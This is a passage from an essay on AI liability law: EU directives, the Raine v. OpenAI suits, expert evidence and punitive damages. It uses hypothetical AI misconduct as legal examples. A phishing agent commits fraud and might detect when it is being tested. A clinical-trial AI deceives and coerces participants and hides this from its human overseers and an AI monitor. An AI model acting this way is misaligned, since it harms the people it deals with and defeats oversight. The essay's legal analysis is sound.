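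The AI Liability Directive would have left national negligence rules in place but made claims easier to prove. Article 3 applied to "high-risk" systems, which the EU's AI Act regulates closely and which include many systems for hiring staff or assessing credit. A person who suspected that such a system had harmed her could ask the company for evidence. If the company refused and she showed that her claim was plausible, a court could order it to disclose what was necessary and proportionate. If the company disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

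Under Article 4, once the victim had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3, the court would presume that the fault had led to the AI system's output if this was reasonably likely. She still had to prove that the output had caused her loss. If the system was not high-risk, the presumption applied only where the court thought it excessively difficult for her to prove the link between the fault and the output. If the system was high-risk, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove that link.

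In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission presented the presumption in Article 3 as a way to promote disclosure and speed up cases. It expected the exception for accessible evidence to encourage companies to disclose information, make their systems more transparent and keep proper documentation. A company with good records could open them to the victim, who would then have to prove causation herself.

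The phishing victim would have gained little from the proposal. A general business assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so she could not have used Article 3 to get the developer's files, and Article 4 would have helped only after she had proved fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

The companion proposal became law as the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the revised Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can obtain a court order for the defendant's relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets.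 It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would stop a developer from just handing over millions of lines of test logs.

Article 10 leaves the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
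- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the damage is typical of that defect. In complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, even with the defendant's disclosure. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

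The penalty for non-disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer can't be penalized for withholding a report it never wrote. However, poor records may cause the claimant the excessive difficulties that trigger the fallback presumption. Thorough test data helps a developer rebut a presumption, but the developer has to show that the product was as safe as people could rightly expect, not just that it took care.

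A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance of what others know. But leading AI developers produce much of the knowledge about their models' risks, so a company that avoids investigating those risks may help keep a defect undiscoverable.

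The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and professional data. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the phishing victim can't use it to recover the stolen money, even if the malfunction was obvious. The abandoned AI Liability Directive would have applied to such losses wherever national negligence law covered them.

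The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. In May, the EU corrected this date, which was 9 December in the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

Member states have until 9 December to pass their own laws, and many will be late. A survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's lower house passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Until a state passes its law, victims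 there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive, and that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Half-hearted rules and cosmetic explanations

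In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), the German law professor Philipp Hacker called both proposals half-hearted. He objected that AI liability in the EU would rest mainly on disclosure and narrow presumptions about fault, defects and causation, and he wanted a more comprehensive framework. His objection looks stronger now that the EU has dropped one proposal and the other does not help victims of fraud.

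Still, the weakness he identified matters more for compensation than for record-keeping. A developer that can rebut a presumption has a reason to keep evidence, and full strict liability would weaken that reason. The narrow reach of the EU presumptions is a bigger problem for record-keeping than defendants' ability to rebut them.

Developers may also buy explanations that protect them in court without making their models safer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer facing a reversed burden on the $10 million claim has no real safety records but can commission a polished account of how its model works. If the account raises its chance of winning from 20% to 50%, it saves the developer $3 million in expected damages. Real testing and records would save $5 million, so the developer does better with the account if the real work costs over $2 million more. This comparison leaves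 out the claims that real testing would prevent, but a developer may give these little weight if it expects few victims to trace their losses to its model.

The danger is greatest where developers can win a case by showing they took care, which is also where they have the most reason to keep honest records. Rhode Island's bill largely avoids this danger by making the developer's care irrelevant, though its presumption about mental states might create a market for experts willing to testify that an agent never meant to deceive anyone. Under the EU directive, explaining why a product malfunctioned doesn't make it less defective.

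Courts that consider the developer's care could give more weight to records that predate the injury and led to a decision, such as a test report that delayed a release, than to an explanation lawyers commissioned afterwards. A judge can check dates and decisions without settling whether interpretability evidence is reliable. Favoring earlier records would make cosmetic explanations less valuable, although a developer could still produce superficial reports before each release.

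## Whether courts can judge evidence about AI safety

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a court may have to judge evidence about a developer's safety testing. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Ramakrishnan reports that they allege the company cut its safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day ahead of Google. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI cited "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and a safety scorecard it publishes.

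Both accounts could be true. A model can pass every test on a scorecard in a week if the tests are few or easy, so a jury would need to know what the tests measured. It might ask, for example, whether OpenAI tested long conversations, since the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. Jurors don't have to understand neural networks to compare the tests OpenAI planned with the ones it ran, or a short test exchange with the months Adam spent talking to the chatbot.

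Courts may not get to judge the safety evidence for years. In February 2026, a judge combined the case with 11 others in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a move that OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed. Until a trial judge took over, the order paused all 12 cases and barred motions about discovery, though the two sides still had to try to resolve their existing discovery disputes. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The new judge, Ethan Schulman, then approved a leadership team for those lawyers (MLex, 2026, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*). These rulings are about procedure, not the safety evidence. The families were still fighting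 in court on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### What the lawsuits have brought to light

Jacob and Shapira's theory predicts that negligence suits will expose how a company made its safety decisions, while strict liability would leave much of this hidden. Evidence from other industries gives the theory some support. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls. Reynolds partly credited the risk-utility test, because it makes plaintiffs pay an engineer to examine the design closely.

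The Raine case supports the theory only weakly so far. *The Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its tests into a week, so the lawsuit didn't uncover the claim but publicised it more than a year later. Discovery could add far more, such as the original test plan and the safety staff's objections. But that evidence would mostly concern a model from May 2024, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Customers can't do much with a warning about a product they no longer use, though they may learn something about the company.

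The case doesn't show that stricter liability would keep the information hidden, either. The lawyers who asked the court to combine the cases allege defective design as well as a lack of reasonable testing. One related suit also alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. This fits Ramakrishnan's reply to Jacob and Shapira, that plaintiffs hoping for higher damages will look for carelessness even when they could win without proving it. However, lawyers usually plead every claim they can, since they don't know which will survive. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence of how hard they would look for carelessness if it no longer affected the verdict.

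### Doubts about judges, juries and experts

In a 2019 article on automated vehicles, the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin predicted that arguments about blame would turn into costly and needlessly contentious arguments about obscure engineering failures.

Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is probably overblown even for cars. Courts hearing negligence claims against carmakers look at the company's policies, its decision to release the car and the car's overall fatality rate. In claims against employers over dangerous employees, they look at training and accident records. A court could judge the phishing agent's developer similarly, by asking how often the agent committed fraud in tests, how much fraud the company was willing to accept, and who approved the release.

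This is a good answer when a company rushed its tests or ignored the results, but a weaker one when the parties dispute what a failure rate means. Suppose the agent committed fraud in one of a thousand simulated businesses, but nearly all of those businesses could make money honestly. A court would learn little from that result about what the agent does when honest work fails. A low rate would also mean little if the agent could tell it was being tested. The two sides would need experts to argue about this, and the argument could become as expensive as Abraham and Rabin feared.

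Kevin Frazier doubts that judges or state governments have the technical expertise to handle AI liability. Weil replies that juries routinely rely on expert witnesses called by the parties. He adds that strict liability is easier to apply than negligence because nobody has to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field.

Strict liability removes the question of whether the developer was careless, but the court must still decide what caused the harm. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI has alleged that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness. Ramakrishnan suspects that when evidence of causation is unclear, judges would still consider the developer's carelessness without admitting it. He also suggests, more speculatively, that they might dismiss more cases for lack of causation, including some against careless developers.

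The shortage of independent experts seems to be the most serious of these problems, because Weil's reply to Frazier depends on such experts. Ramakrishnan is concerned about former employees' financial ties to AI companies and about the companies' influence on universities. He quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues that even academics who refuse the industry's money can't choose a truly independent direction, because their success depends on what other researchers accept. A victim could therefore obtain every relevant document and still find no independent expert to explain them to a jury.

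The malfunction rule would let a plaintiff reach the jury without an expert, but the developer could still call its own engineers to testify. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, though they rarely do, and they would have to choose from the same small group of experts.

### Whether a court would admit interpretability evidence

Suppose, before releasing the phishing agent, the developer ran an interpretability tool that translates the agent's internal activity into text. The tool flagged some test runs as deceptive, and the developer released the agent anyway. The victim's expert wants to tell the jury that these flags revealed a plan to defraud people.

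In a federal court, the judge would first apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from a reliable method reliably applied to the case. This rule will govern any expert evidence in a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. A judge refused to pause that suit in April, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). California's state courts, which are hearing the Raine case, have their own tests, one of which requires a new scientific technique to be generally accepted by the relevant scientists.

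In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested several questions federal judges might ask to assess whether scientific testimony is reliable, none of them decisive alone. Judges can ask whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

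The tool would do fairly well on testing. Researchers can train a model to deceive in a known way and see whether the tool detects the deception. They can also suppress the internal activity that the tool describes as deceptive and see whether the frauds stop. The developer would object that deception planted by researchers may look different from deception that a model learned by itself.

Error rates would cause more trouble. Suppose the agent committed fraud in 100 of 100,000 test runs, and the tool catches 90% of frauds but also flags 2% of honest runs. It would correctly flag 90 runs and wrongly flag 1,998, so only about one flag in 23 would be right. The developer could argue that it had good reason to distrust the tool. The victim could reply that the developer's staff should have read all 2,088 flagged runs and would have found 90 frauds. A jury could easily follow that dispute, but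 only if someone had measured the tool's error rates on a similar agent.

As evidence of acceptance, the developer could cite Anthropic, a leading company in the field. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and that the team was shifting towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was already using such tools as the basis for monitors in production, but the team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

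That caveat would be useful in cross-examination, but it shouldn't by itself keep the evidence out. A company needs a very reliable tool if that tool is the only safeguard protecting the public from a dangerous model, but a jury can consider a less reliable one alongside emails and test results. Anthropic's use of these tools in its own business also supports admitting the evidence, because when *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the judges gave weight to whether experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit.

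The expert's conclusion must also follow from the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. A judge might therefore let the victim's expert testify about which runs the tool flagged and how often such flags are right, but not that the agent "intended" to steal. This narrower testimony may be all the victim needs, since her claim is about what the developer knew and did.

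### Records that need no interpretability

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can document their work well without fully understanding their models. They want developers to record every safety measure and every new capability they discover, including unexpected ones that appear during training. Each major release would come with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Developers would also explain how they weighed risks against other goals. A safety board with the power to halt development would oversee the developers.

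These records would suit a court well because most describe human decisions. A jury in the Raine case could read why OpenAI thought a week was enough, if the company had written down its reasons at the time.

Kierans and colleagues also think that the law already gives companies a reason to keep such records. They rely on a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat unseaworthy because it had no working radio, even though most tugs had none. Courts can likewise find an AI developer careless even if it did what its rivals did. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests in voluntary guidance that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks, and *Catastrophic Liability* concludes that many companies may already be breaching their duty of care because they appear to have no such plan. That conclusion goes too far, because a jury may treat voluntary guidance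 as evidence of what reasonable care requires but doesn't have to, and a victim would still need to show that a plan would have prevented her injury.

Paperwork can also hide problems. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found that people in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster went through formal safety procedures while overlooking uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and his co-authors propose independent audits, which might help.

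They also suggest capping the liability of developers that earn a safety certificate, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for American nuclear operators. A cap might reassure lawyers like those who told cybersecurity investigators not to write reports. Weil argues against copying the Act for AI. He says that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can write rules that would make AI models safe at every level of capability, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

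### Proving that a skipped test caused the harm

When a developer skips a test, a court has no results to examine, however good the developer's records are. A victim who proves that skipping the test was careless must also show that running it would have prevented her loss. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil considers this a reason to prefer strict liability, because AI models are so opaque that the link between the skipped test and the loss may be hard to prove.

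Several things must all be true, which makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the test would have exposed the frauds, a 70% chance that the developer would then have tried to fix the agent, and a 90% chance that the fix would have worked. Each is more likely than not, but the chance that all three would have happened is only about 38%, so the victim loses on a strict reading of the ordinary standard of proof.

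*Zuchowicz v. United States* shows how a court can infer that carelessness caused a harm. A patient developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose. Her family had to show that the overdose caused the disease, rather than the drug itself, which might have harmed her even at the proper dose. Because doctors limit doses to reduce the risk of harm, the court allowed the inference that the overdose was to blame and left the careless party to produce evidence that it wasn't.

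Under this reasoning, the phishing agent's victim would not need to do the multiplication. Skipping a fraud test is careless because it raises the chance of releasing an agent that commits fraud, and this agent did commit fraud. The inference is reasonable if the test usually catches such behaviour, but much less reasonable if it catches only one fraudulent agent in twenty. The parties might therefore still need experts to estimate how often the test catches fraudulent agents.

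*Zuchowicz* does not bind California's courts, but Ramakrishnan cites a helpful decision from the state's highest court. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. Nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have witnessed the accident as well as attempted a rescue. Similarly, a safety test that a developer skipped might have prevented the harm and would have provided evidence about it.

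When a company has failed to warn people of a danger, courts often presume that the injured person would have heeded a proper warning. If courts also presumed that a developer would have heeded a bad test result, the developer could rebut this only by arguing that it would have released the agent anyway, which few companies would want to tell a jury.

### Putting a price on a catastrophe that didn't happen

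Weil's proposal for punitive damages would give juries their hardest task. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm.

Ordinary compensation would come to $10 million. But the jury also finds that releasing this system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Since no company could pay for the catastrophe itself, Weil would make the company pay for the risk now, through $20 million in punitive damages to each of the 100 participants.

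American law is an obstacle to the punitive damages Weil proposes. He acknowledges that plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness, and that courts dislike punitive awards many times larger than the compensation. His award would be 200 times larger. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the doctrine, but they can't override the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include almost all the victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

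The formula must also include the probability that a near miss happens and someone sues, because a developer pays punitive damages only in that case. If that happened after only one release in ten, a developer that created $2 billion of expected harm would expect to pay $200 million if the jury's award equaled that harm. The jury would have to award $20 billion to make the developer bear the full risk. Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely.

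It is hard to see how a jury could settle on 0.2% as the probability of a catastrophe. Each participant should receive $2 million if the true figure is 0.02%, and $200 million if it is 2%. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate the rate, and an expert who offered an estimate would struggle to tell a judge applying Rule 702 how often such estimates are wrong.

Weil calls estimating the risk from an AI system a formidable challenge for juries, but he points out that regulators face it too, since anyone who decides how much safety to require needs at least a rough idea of the risk. Regulators have to estimate it before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury knows that a particular system failed and how. In his example, the jury would know that the system had lied to its overseers and fooled its monitor, which is evidence about what it might have done with more power.

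The jury would have more information than a regulator, but it would also need a more precise estimate of the danger, because the damages would depend on that estimate. If the jury overestimated the danger tenfold, the developer would pay ten times what it should. A regulator can require a test or delay a release after deciding only that the danger is too high to ignore.
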